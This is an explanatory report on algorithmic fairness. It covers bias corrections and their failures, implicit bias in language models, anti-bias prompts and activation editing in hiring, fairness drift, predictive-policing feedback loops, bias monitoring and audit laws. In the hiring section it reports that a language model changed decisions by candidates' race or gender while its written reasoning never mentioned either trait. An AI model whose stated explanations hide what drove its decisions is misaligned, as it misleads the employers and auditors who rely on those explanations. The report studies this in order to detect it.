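| Between 5 and 20 points | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 5 points | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The best results came from the law school data, where one model's gap fell from 35.1 points to 3.0. The clearest harm was in farm loans, where a gap between types of business rose from 0.9 points to 3.1. In nine of the 21 combinations, including every model for criminal justice and income, the gap never fell below 10 points.

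Narla concludes that developers should measure the original gap before they apply a correction. That is sensible, but the corrections did little harm to systems that were already nearly fair. All four stayed well within the target for selection rates, and of the three whose gaps grew, one went from 1.8 points to 1.9. In a second run on the farm loans, which aimed for equalized odds, one model's gap in error rates rose from 7.3 points to 17.7, which is a stronger warning.

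Most of the failures to reduce the largest gap were measurement problems. The criminal justice test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American, so a single decision could change the largest gap a lot. When Narla counted only groups with at least 30 people, the correction reduced the gap in 13 of the 14 combinations. The criminal justice models still had gaps of 16 to 20 points.

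The remaining failure came from choosing thresholds on the same records used to train the model. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, can fit its training records almost perfectly, so its scores on those records don't reliably indicate how it will score new people. For student results, the forest's gap rose from 23.5 points to 36.3. When Narla chose the thresholds on records he had kept out of training, the gap fell to 0.7 points.

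A smaller gap between groups can also hide worse treatment for everyone. One consumer loan model originally predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After the correction, the ratio was 0.97, close to equality. But the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, up from less than 4%, although only 20% actually defaulted. Part of this change came from the tool's different definition of accuracy, but Narla did not test that effect separately.

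### Hiding a bias or removing it

Since Gonen and Goldberg (2019) published *Lipstick on a Pig*, a study of word embeddings, researchers have worried that corrections hide bias. Earlier researchers had removed the component that distinguished male words from female ones, so that "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he". Gonen and Goldberg found that "nurse" was still close to other stereotypically female occupations, and that a simple classifier could recover the old association from these neighbours.

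*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for a similar problem in eight language models that developers had tuned to avoid offensive answers. GPT-4 did well on existing bias tests. For example, when a question gave too little information to choose between two people, 98% of the time it correctly answered that it could not tell. The researchers then used an indirect test, adapted from one psychologists use on people. The prompt gives the model two names or groups and a shuffled list of words, and tells it to write one of the two beside each word.

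An earlier version of the study, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, sets out the score. For "girl" and "boy" with words for humanities and science subjects, it is:

bias = (humanities share of the words paired with "girl") + (science share of the words paired with "boy") − 1

A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means every word fits the stereotype. In one answer, GPT-4 assigned seven words to each side, and five of each seven fitted the stereotype, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. Across more than 33,000 prompts, the models showed stereotyped associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes, and larger models tended to show stronger associations.

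The test requires the model to choose, so a high score does not prove that the model would treat anyone unfairly. Bai and colleagues therefore added decisions that compare two people, such as which of two candidates should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one. GPT-4 more often recommended the white candidate for the executive job. Bias was weaker in these decisions than in word associations, but still significant on average.

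All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones give similar results on word associations. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) tested seven models that showed no bias when asked directly. In most categories, they still paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender". *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested whether models associate Straattaal, an urban variety of Dutch, with names that suggest a migration background. Every model did, and the association was among the strongest in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. It may partly reflect who speaks Straattaal, so it is weaker evidence of prejudice than pairing "transgender" with negative words. Letting a model reason before it answers may help, but *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias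 in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this reduced implicit bias only in some cases.

### Anti-bias instructions in hiring

An employer that rents a language model cannot retrain it, so the easiest correction is to instruct it not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. They gave models real résumés with names that signalled race and gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. In this simple setting the instructions worked, leaving the gaps between racial and gender groups close to zero.

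The researchers then kept the instructions the same but added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 percentage points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta. Asking for an explanation before the answer removed these gaps, but they came back when the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

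Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but deleting it made little difference. The bias was also not evident from the written explanations. In one condition, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the signal of race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either trait.

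The tasks differ, which may explain why the direction of the bias seems to conflict with the results of Bai and colleagues. A model could recommend more Black candidates for interview and still tend to give them the lower-status job when it has to divide two jobs between two people.

Studies from 2026 support the idea that the direction of a model's bias depends on what it is asked to decide. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that ten of twelve models from 2024 or later favoured women for interviews, while GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender. Its prompts contained no anti-bias instruction, so the study does not show whether such instructions now work more reliably. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues asked five older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same work history,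 education and skills. Every model estimated more for the men, by 1% to 2.8%, although part of the difference came from adjectives such as "decisive" and "empathetic" that the researchers had added. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire women but recommended lower pay for them. An employer that tested only interview decisions might try to correct a bias towards women and leave women worse off overall.

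Karvonen and Marks also tried to correct the models internally. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for prompts about white candidates and for prompts about Black candidates, and took the difference as a "race direction", u. While the model read a résumé, they moved each activation, v, to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, b:

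new v = v − (v·u − b) u

If the white average along u were 3 and the Black average 1, every candidate's value would be set to the midpoint, 2. The researchers did the same for gender. Gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. Most models' performance dropped only slightly, though one lost 3.7 points on a general knowledge test.

This correction closely resembles the kind that Gonen and Goldberg criticised, so the same worry applies. However, although the researchers derived the directions from a separate set of invented scenarios, the edit also reduced the gap when the only clue to race was membership of a university's alumni network. That suggests it removed more than the effect of names. The researchers tested only interview decisions, and compared only Black with white candidates and men with women. An employer can also edit activations only in a model whose internal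 workings it controls.

### Tests to run before release

A correction should pass most of the following tests before it affects anyone. The first four apply to any decision system and the fifth to language models.

1. Run the original and corrected systems on the same recent cases, which developers have used neither for training nor for choosing the correction. The sample must be large enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between wrongly flagged shares of 10% and 12.2%, a test needs about 3,200 people in each group, or four times as many in total as Amsterdam's pilot.
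2. Check groups that the correction did not target, and combinations of groups, but set a minimum size before interpreting any gap. Parents in Amsterdam are the obvious example.
3. Report each group's selection and error rates as well as the gap between them, at several thresholds. This would reveal a lender that achieved equality by predicting default for everyone more often.
4. Check the results against a second measure of the outcome. If investigators or managers supplied the labels, ask different people to judge a sample of cases without knowing the system's decision or, where possible, the person's group.
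5. Test a language model with the exact prompt, company description and selection limit that the employer will use. Vary indirect clues such as universities as well as names, and test every output that the employer relies on, including salaries and job recommendations.
6. Decide beforehand which results would stop the release, and apply the same tests to whatever process would replace the system. When Amsterdam ended its pilot, it went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

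## How a corrected system becomes unfair again

A system can pass every test before release and fail the same tests a year later, even if nobody has changed it. The people it assesses may be different by then, which may have happened in Amsterdam. A system that developers keep retraining has a further problem, because its own decisions affect which records it later learns from.

### What happens when base rates change

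The employer's tool from the worked example selects 80% of suitable applicants and 20% of unsuitable ones in both groups. The next year, a large company opens near where most of group B live and hires many of the suitable people. Only 300 of the employer's 1,000 applicants from B are now suitable, down from 500, while nothing changes for A.

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) shows which fairness measures still hold after a change like this. As before, p is the base rate, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

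1. Suitable people make up a share p of the group, and the tool selects a share TPR of them. They add p × TPR to the selection rate.
2. Unsuitable people make up the remaining 1 − p, and the tool selects a share FPR of them. They add (1 − p) × FPR.
3. The selection rate is the sum of the two:

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

4. Precision is the part of that sum that comes from suitable people:

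precision = (p × TPR) / (selection rate)

B's selection rate was 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50. It is now 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38.

| Group B | At release | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% |
| Ratio to A's selection rate | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Precision | 80% | 63% |

The tool has not changed, but it now shows adverse impact under the four-fifths rule. It has also lost predictive parity, because B's precision has fallen while A's is still 80%. It still satisfies equalized odds, because each error rate is calculated only among suitable people or only among unsuitable people, so the number of people in each category doesn't affect it. The groups would no longer be equal on the measure that Amsterdam chose, the share of a whole group that the system wrongly selects, because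 that share would rise from 10% to 14% for B.

Asiaee and Aryan prove that demographic parity can hold both before and after a change in base rates only if the tool is no better than chance in either group, or if the changes in the two groups happen to cancel out. The selection rate can also be written as FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), so each percentage point that p falls lowers it by TPR − FPR, or 0.6 of a point here. In the example, A's base rate would also have to fall by 20 points for the changes to cancel out. That fall would preserve predictive parity too. Precision is especially sensitive to the base rate when the outcome is rare. If B's base rate fell to 10%, the tool's precision for B would be only 31%.

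### When error rates change too

The result assumes that, within each group, suitable applicants look the same in the data as before, as do unsuitable ones, and that only the mix of the two changes. This is plausible for a disease that becomes more common in one group but causes the same symptoms, but less plausible for the employer. If the new company hired the strongest candidates from B, the suitable people who still apply would tend to have lower scores, and the tool would reject more of them. New writing software could make unsuitable applicants' résumés look better. Either change could affect error rates more in one group than in the other, and equalized odds would then fail as well.

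Selection rates cannot reveal which kind of change has happened. If the assumption holds, the employer can work out B's new base rate without knowing who is suitable:

p = (selection rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR) = (0.38 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.30

But B's selection rate would also be 38% if half of B's applicants were still suitable and the true positive rate had fallen to 56%. The tool would then reject 220 of B's 500 suitable applicants instead of 100. To tell the two cases apart, the employer needs evidence of which applicants were suitable, including those it rejected.

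Asiaee and Aryan propose a repair that estimates each group's new base rate in roughly this way and then sets new thresholds for each group. In a test on simulated data, it cut the gap in selection rates from 10.6 percentage points to 2.0. The combined gap in error rates rose from 2.9 points to about 15, as expected when the two measures conflict. Title VII would bar US employers from using this repair. In the simulations, equalized odds also stayed stable when base rates changed, but the researchers had built the data to satisfy their assumption, so this result checks the algebra and is little evidence of how often real changes take this form.

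Evidence from hospitals suggests that error rates often do change. Davis, Dorn and colleagues introduced the term "fairness drift" in *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025). They trained three models on 2013 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities and followed the models until 2023, using 1.74 million operations in all. The models predicted whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days. Over the period, women's share of the operations rose from 7.6% to 11.5%, and the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%.

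All three models became less accurate, and the gaps between men and women in accuracy and specificity (100% minus the false positive rate) grew in each. For pneumonia, both measures fell more for Black patients than for white patients. If only base rates had changed, specificity would have stayed the same, so the theorem's assumption did not hold here. An organisation that relies on equalized odds because it holds when base rates change still has to check its models' error rates.

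By another measure, the pneumonia model became fairer. Its risk estimates had been slightly less well calibrated for women than for men. Calibration then worsened for men and stayed about the same for women, so the gap narrowed.

Davis and colleagues also tested versions of the models that they recalibrated whenever overall calibration deteriorated. For readmission, this returned the accuracy gap between men and women to near its original size. For pneumonia, it improved calibration more for men, who made up 91% of patients, and so widened a calibration gap that had been narrowing. It also improved the pneumonia model for both Black and white patients but did not close the accuracy gap that had emerged between them. The study was exploratory and did not correct for the many trends it tested, so any single trend deserves some caution. There still seems to be good support for the general finding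 that updating a model for the whole population does not reliably restore fairness between groups.

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* attributes drift mainly to changes in patients' characteristics and in how common the outcome is. Sudden drift is easier to notice than gradual drift. Davis and colleagues cite a sepsis-detection model whose alerts rose by 43% early in the coronavirus pandemic, after which its users temporarily turned it off. When accuracy declines slowly for a small group, the system's overall accuracy may barely change.

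### Frozen home values in Cook County

Fairness drift is unusually easy to see in property tax, because sale prices keep showing what homes are worth after an assessor has set their official values. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, revalues a third of its area each year, so each official value normally stays in force for three years. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) studied what happened when the county introduced the same valuation system in three areas, one after another.

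Liu's basic measure is the assessment ratio, a home's official value divided by its sale price. If every home has the same ratio, every owner pays the same rate of tax on what the home is worth. In Cook County, cheaper homes had higher ratios, so their owners paid more than their share. Liu measures the strength of this pattern with the price slope, the slope of a line relating the logarithm of the ratio to the logarithm of the price. A slope of zero is fair by this standard. With a slope of −0.46, a home that sells for twice as much as another has a ratio about 27% lower.

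The county used to value homes with a simple statistical model for each township, which staff then adjusted by hand without documenting the changes. A new assessor introduced a machine-learning model with much more detailed location data. The county began using it in Chicago in 2021, in the northern suburbs in 2022 and in the southern suburbs in 2023. To estimate the new model's effect, Liu compared the change in the price slope in each area that switched with the change over the same months in areas that were not switching. This removes countywide trends from the estimate.

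| | Chicago, 2021 | Northern suburbs, 2022 | Southern suburbs, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the price slope | +0.22 | +0.03 to +0.05, not significant | About 0, not significant |
| Average valuation error before | 40.0% | 17.1% | 26.7% |
| Average valuation error after | 28.0% | 15.9% | 26.7% |

In Chicago the slope had been −0.43 in 2020, so the reform removed about half of the over-assessment of cheaper homes relative to expensive ones. The improvement lasted for the two years that Liu tracked and remained after owners' appeals. For a $200,000 home compared with one worth $543,000, it amounted to a tax cut of about $660 a year, if the whole change came from lowering the cheaper home's assessed value. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the comparison involves only three areas. Liu's preferred test gives a p-value of 0.03 in one version of the analysis and 0.08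 in another. The reform also introduced new data and procedures, so the new model may not account for all of the improvement.

Liu also found that, before the reform, Chicago homes in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents had lower ratios than homes of the same price in neighbourhoods with fewer. The reform seemed to shrink this difference too, but the evidence is weaker, and similar changes appeared at other revaluations.

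The northern suburbs had little room for improvement, since their old values were fairly accurate. More surprisingly, the new system made no detectable difference in the southern suburbs when it arrived, even though their price slope in 2017 was −0.46, about as bad as Chicago's.

Part of the explanation is that the slope had already moved from −0.46 to −0.38 while the 2017 values were frozen. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. A simplified example shows how such price changes can narrow the gap in tax rates. Suppose the assessor values a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $500,000 home at $400,000. The ratios of official value to price are 1.2 and 0.8, so the owner of the cheaper home pays tax at 1.5 times the other owner's rate. The cheaper home's price then rises by 50% and the other's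 by 25%, while the official values stay the same. The ratios fall to 0.80 and 0.64, and the cheaper home's tax rate falls to 1.25 times the other's.

Drift therefore made the tax fairer in the southern suburbs. If the prices of expensive homes had risen faster, frozen values would have made it less fair. The assessor could have used sales records to predict which would happen.

Price growth in cheap neighbourhoods then stalled in 2023, just as the new values took effect. The model had valued each neighbourhood at roughly the level its prices had reached, so its values were too high where prices had been rising fastest. In Chicago, where prices in such neighbourhoods kept rising, the same kind of model left those neighbourhoods under-assessed. Liu's data fit this explanation well but do not establish why the 2023 values were no more accurate than the old ones.

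The system would have appeared to improve fairness greatly if it had been evaluated only in Chicago, and to do nothing if it had been evaluated only in the southern suburbs. The southern result is weak evidence against the system, because rising prices had already removed part of the problem it was meant to fix.

### When decisions shape the data

The usual response to drift is to retrain a system on recent records, but the system's own decisions can distort those records. For example, if a system decides where police patrol, the crimes that officers come across and record will all be from those places.

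Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, built a simple mathematical model of this problem. Take two districts, East and West, with exactly the same amount of crime. Police have 6 recorded crimes for East and 4 for West, perhaps because they used to patrol East more. The city has one officer, and the same thing happens every day:

1. The system picks a district at random, in proportion to its records. East has a 60% chance and West a 40% chance.
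2. The officer goes there and has the same chance of finding a crime in either district, say 50%.
3. If the officer finds a crime, the system adds one record for that district. It adds nothing for the other district, whatever happened there.
4. The system uses the updated records to choose the next day's patrol.

On the first day, East gains 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 records on average, and West gains 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The new records have the same 6:4 ratio as the old ones and seem to confirm them, so no one could tell from the data that the districts are equally safe.

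Luck matters too, because an early discovery makes another patrol in the same place more likely. Ensign and colleagues use a known theorem to show that East's long-run share of patrols is drawn at random from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting records. If East starts with 6 records and West with 4, East's share averages 60% but typically differs from that by about 15 percentage points, and West ends up with more patrols roughly one time in four. With 600 and 400 records, the average is still 60%, but the typical difference is only about 1.5 points. A larger set of biased records therefore makes the outcome more predictable but doesn't move the average closer to the correct 50%.

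If the crime rates differ at all, the model predicts that the district with the higher rate will eventually get all the patrols. Suppose a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in East and 11% of the time in West. Each patrol in West adds slightly more records on average, which attracts more patrols. A fair split, in proportion to the crime rates, would send about 48% of patrols to East and 52% to West. The shift is slow, though. If each district starts with 100 records and the system never discards any, West would need roughly 200,000 records before it received even two-thirds of the patrols.

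The problem gets much worse if the system instead always sends the officer to the district with the most records. East has 6 records and West has 4, so the officer goes to East every day, and West's count never rises above 4.

| Patrol rule | Equal crime | Unequal crime |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to records | Long-run shares depend on the starting records and luck | The district with more crime eventually gets every patrol |
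| Always to the district with the most records | The district that starts ahead gets every patrol | The district that starts ahead gets every patrol, even if the other has more crime |

Police forces with few officers may come close to following this winner-takes-all rule. *FairSense* (2025), a study of long-term fairness, simulates a system that sends extra police to the 50 locations with the highest predicted crime. The location ranked 51st gets no extra police, even if its predicted crime is almost the same as that of the location ranked 50th.

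Crimes residents report weaken the loop because they can enter the records even when no officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues tested this with data on drug crime in Oakland, California. One area had 609 recorded incidents and another had 7, but estimates based partly on health surveys suggested that drug use was much more similar, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. If patrols were proportional to estimated drug use, the first area would get 61% of them. When the simulated system learned only from crimes that officers discovered, the first area ended up with all the patrols. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the researchers' formula gives that area about 66% of patrols.

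They also propose breaking the loop by discarding some of the records from heavily patrolled places. If East gets 60% of patrols, the system discards 60% of the crimes that officers discover there and 40% of those they discover in West. East then gains 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12 records a day and West gains 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the records gradually even out. The researchers also tested this correction on PredPol, a commercial system that US police forces have used. PredPol's predictions varied wildly between simulations without the correction, but with it they stayed around the correct ratio, though they were still noisy.

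### Whether such loops are realistic

The model leaves out a lot, including deterrence, so a patrol never prevents a crime. A serious limitation is its assumption that discovered and reported crimes both reflect true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues accept that their correction may fail if this assumption is wrong. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used only crimes reported by victims. Districts where victims were less likely to report crimes got fewer predicted hot spots, regardless of how much crime they had.

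The best field evidence against racial bias in these systems is a randomised trial in Los Angeles, where an algorithm chose where to send police on some days and human analysts chose on others. Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between the two sets of days. This is good evidence that the algorithm was not much worse than the analysts in the short run. But the trial did not examine where police would concentrate after long use, as Semsar and colleagues point out. The analysts could also have created a similar feedback loop if they chose places using records of earlier patrols.

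Semsar and colleagues tested that possibility in a simulation of Baltimore. They replayed the city's recorded crimes over 300 days, assumed that officers detect some of them and residents report others, and updated the predictions each day. They compared PredPol with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many recent crimes. Both produced feedback loops. PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of eight combinations of settings, and had the smallest average gap in police presence between Black and white neighbourhoods in five. In some settings the bias was towards over-policing white neighbourhoods, the opposite of what earlier researchers had found in Oakland.

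The researchers conclude that PredPol was fairer at first but amplified bias faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. But in five of the eight settings, the gap in police presence changed fastest under a hot-spot method that used only the past month's crimes. The simulation also ignores deterrence and treats crimes known to the police as if they were all the crimes committed. Even so, it gives a police force good reason to doubt that switching off its software would end the loop.

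### Models that learn from model output

A similar loop may affect language models as more of the text online comes from other models. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that people can also carry bias from one model to the next, because those who work with a biased model tend to adopt its biases, make biased decisions and so produce biased text and feedback for training later models. Each step is plausible, but measuring the whole loop would require following people across several generations of models.

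Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested the part of the loop that does not involve people. They trained a small language model on 27,752 short biographies of people in 28 professions. The model then read the opening of each biography and wrote the rest. The researchers trained it further on these partly synthetic biographies and repeated the process five times. After each round, they had the model choose between two professions for real people and compared its true positive rates for men and women.

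The score for the gap between men and women, where lower is fairer, rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over the five rounds. For some professions the change followed stereotypes, with the model becoming relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors. Meanwhile the model got better at predicting its training text, because more and more of that text resembled its own writing. A developer who watched only that measure would have thought training was going well. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed in the first round, when the fairness gap had already grown to 15.8. By the fifth round, the test score had dropped from 42% to 32%.

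The gap did not always keep growing. In another version of the experiment, the model saw three sample biographies and wrote new ones from scratch. The gap score rose to 18.8 by the second round, then fell to 13.5. By then the model had become much worse, scoring about 25% on the four-option general knowledge test, the score expected from guessing.

Proskurina and colleagues also tried starting every round from the same earlier model, so that only the synthetic text carried over. The gap still grew, to 17.9 with the openings of real biographies and 18.9 without them, but the model lost less of its general knowledge. These results come from one small model and one set of biographies. Large developers can filter synthetic text and mix it with human writing. Other researchers have found that keeping enough human text can prevent or reduce the general decline in quality, but this experiment did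 not test whether it also prevents the growth in bias.

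## Deciding when to audit again, and who does it

A system's fairness can drift, so an audit result goes out of date and an organisation needs a rule for when to audit again. It can audit on fixed dates, after each change to the system, or when continuous monitoring of the system's decisions shows that the figures have crossed a limit.

### Three schedules and what they miss

Fixed audit dates are simple and hard to evade, because nobody can postpone an audit by arguing that nothing has happened. But a gap that opens just after a yearly audit can last almost a year before anyone looks, and auditors may never find one that opens and closes between audits.

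Auditing after each change catches faults that developers introduce, such as by retraining a model or lowering a threshold. For a language model, a change to the prompt has to count as a change to the system, since details about an employer can reopen a gap that anti-bias instructions had closed. An employer that rents its software may not know that the vendor has changed it. More seriously, auditing only after changes to the system misses all fairness drift, including the drift in Cook County while official home values stayed frozen. Liu concludes that audits should follow market movements instead of the calendar.

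Monitoring can catch drift early, but only in the things an organisation measures. When the employer lost suitable applicants from group B to a new company, the change would have appeared within months in its selection rates, but not in its error rates. Monitoring that only compared predicted costs with actual costs would never have exposed the bias in the care-management system.

An organisation probably needs monitoring to detect drift, an audit after each change to find new faults, and audits on fixed dates to find problems that nobody thought to monitor.

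### The cumulative-sum monitor

A common way to monitor a gap is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which comes from factory quality control. It adds up small gaps over time, so it can detect a lasting problem that never looks serious in any one month:

S = max(0, previous S + gap − slack)

The gap is group A's selection rate minus group B's for the month. The slack is a gap small enough to ignore. An alarm goes off when S rises above a set limit. S never falls below zero, because otherwise a long run of good months could push it far below zero and delay the alarm when a real problem began.

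Suppose an employer sets the slack at 0.02 and the limit at 0.10:

| Month | Gap | Previous S + gap − slack | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0 + 0.00 − 0.02 = −0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0 + 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0 + 0.03 − 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.01 + 0.05 − 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.04 + 0.06 − 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.07 | 0.08 + 0.07 − 0.02 | 0.13: alarm |

The alarm goes off in month six, although no single month had a gap as large as 0.10. The effect of a single bad month fades. One gap of 0.07 would raise S to 0.05, and three months without a gap would return it to zero. If the gap stays constant, the wait in months is roughly the limit divided by (gap − slack), so a steady gap of 0.07 sets off the alarm in the third month and one of 0.03 in the eleventh.

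A gap in the other direction is negative and lowers S, so the employer needs a second sum with the groups swapped to detect it. Amsterdam would have missed that its model's bias had reversed if it had watched only for harm to non-Dutch applicants.

The settings also determine what an alarm means. Narla subtracts a permitted gap of 0.10 as well as a slack of 0.01, so only gaps above 0.11 add to the sum, and none of the six months in the table would have done so. His version detects a lasting breach of the permitted gap, while the employer's detects movement towards one. He tested his version only on drift he had simulated.

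### False alarms, missed drift and small groups

A lower alarm limit catches drift sooner but produces more false alarms. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (*KAISEN*, 2026) measured this trade-off for 16 diseases in simulated patients, using three random versions of the population for each disease. After a stable period, they made the model miss more and more sick patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. They recalculated the gap in error rates after every batch of 1,200 patients and tested alarm limits of about four, six and eight times the gap's normal variation.

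| Alarm limit | Drift detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times normal variation | 41 of 48 runs | 1.5 batches | 59 | 10 batches |
| 6 times | 40 of 48 | 2.5 batches | 27 | 21 batches |
| 8 times | 38 of 48 | 2.9 batches | 11 | 52 batches |

At the middle limit, the faulty model scored about 3,000 patients on average before an alarm. Seven runs produced no correct alarm at any limit.

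At the middle limit, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three random versions of the population, and seven of the eight missed drifts came from another, so settings copied from another organisation may work poorly. Roy and colleagues therefore advise setting the limit on data from the population the system will serve, and setting it again when that population changes. But their monitor measures each gap against the average gap in its first eight batches, which was already about 20 percentage points. A system that starts out unfair causes no alarm unless it gets worse, and resetting the monitor after a drift makes the new, larger gap the baseline.

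False alarms are also the main drawback of monitoring. An organisation that monitors 100 jobs at the strictest of these settings should expect about two false alarms each period. If each led to a full audit, staff would soon ignore the alarms or switch the monitor off. It makes more sense to quickly check for data errors and look at the next batch first, and to order an audit only if the gap persists. Monitoring costs little once an organisation records its decisions and the groups people belong to.

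Small groups make both kinds of error more likely. Suppose each group has 100 applicants a month and the tool selects half of each in the long run. Chance alone will produce a gap of about 6 points in a typical month. With the employer's slack and limit, these chance gaps would set off a false alarm roughly once a year in each direction. Waiting until a fixed number of people have applied reduces the noise but delays the alarm, and the delay is longest for the smallest groups.

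Tests on small groups can also miss large gaps. In the simulated data, the gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not statistically significant for any disease. But the smallest age group had only about 30 patients who were ill, so the test could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more. Roy and colleagues recommend reporting the smallest detectable gap beside every result, which would stop readers from taking a nonsignificant result from a weak test as evidence that there is no large gap.

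### Late outcomes and missing group data

Some fairness measures can't be calculated until the outcomes of a system's decisions are known. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) replays the COMPAS scores from Broward County in the order they were made. COMPAS predicts reoffending within two years, so nobody can confirm a false positive until two years have passed. Once the first outcomes were final, the monitor took less than a month to detect that the false positive rates for Black and white defendants differed by more than the permitted 10 points. A court relying on this monitor would still have used the scores for two years without a warning.

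An organisation can watch selection rates in the meantime, since they don't depend on outcomes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) proposes also tracking how much each feature contributes to the scores. If postcode begins to matter more than it did in the training data, for example, something about the applicants has changed. Such a change is a reason to investigate, but it does not show who gains or loses. The method would also miss a case where applicants look the same as before but the same qualifications no longer predict good work.

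Group data can be missing. In the pymetrics records, sex was missing for 52% of applicants, and race for even more. Missing data can distort the measured gap between groups even if willingness to report depends only on whether an applicant was selected, not on their group. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 applicants from A and 380 of 1,000 from B, an impact ratio of 0.76. If 80% of selected applicants and 40% of rejected ones report their group, the records will show 400 selected out of 600 from A and 304 out of 552 from B. The ratio becomes 0.83, so the tool seems to pass the four-fifths rule. An organisation should therefore collect group data before the decision and monitor how many people report it.

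Collecting more of these data raises a privacy objection. Continual auditing requires an organisation to keep a record of people's race or health for as long as it uses the system, and someone could leak or misuse that record. An amendment to the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the online collection *AI Act Documents*, now lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. One sensible safeguard is to store group data apart from the decision system and give auditors only totals, as Amsterdam did with the journalists who studied Smart Check. Totals protect people less well in small groups, where a count of one or two may identify somebody.

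### What the law requires

**New York City.** Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, employers and employment agencies may use automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the previous year. They must also tell candidates about the tool. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *AEDT FAQ* says enforcement began on 5 July 2023. It also says the law does not require any particular action based on the audit results. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might break others.

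Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to candidates. Student investigators for *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer that published nothing is exempt or ignoring the law.

The city has had the same difficulty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit found enforcement "ineffective", partly because compliance reviews were inaccurate. The Comptroller's staff found 17 possible breaches among 32 companies where the city had found one problem, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026),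 a compliance guide. The Comptroller's statement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, adds that the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* notes that the city has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

**Colorado.** The state's 2024 act would have required organisations that use high-risk systems to complete an impact assessment at least once a year, and another within 90 days of any intentional and substantial modification. It would also have required them to review each system annually to make sure that it was not causing discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) delayed these duties from February to 30 June 2026. The AI company xAI challenged the act in court, and a federal magistrate judge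 blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, as McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* recounts.

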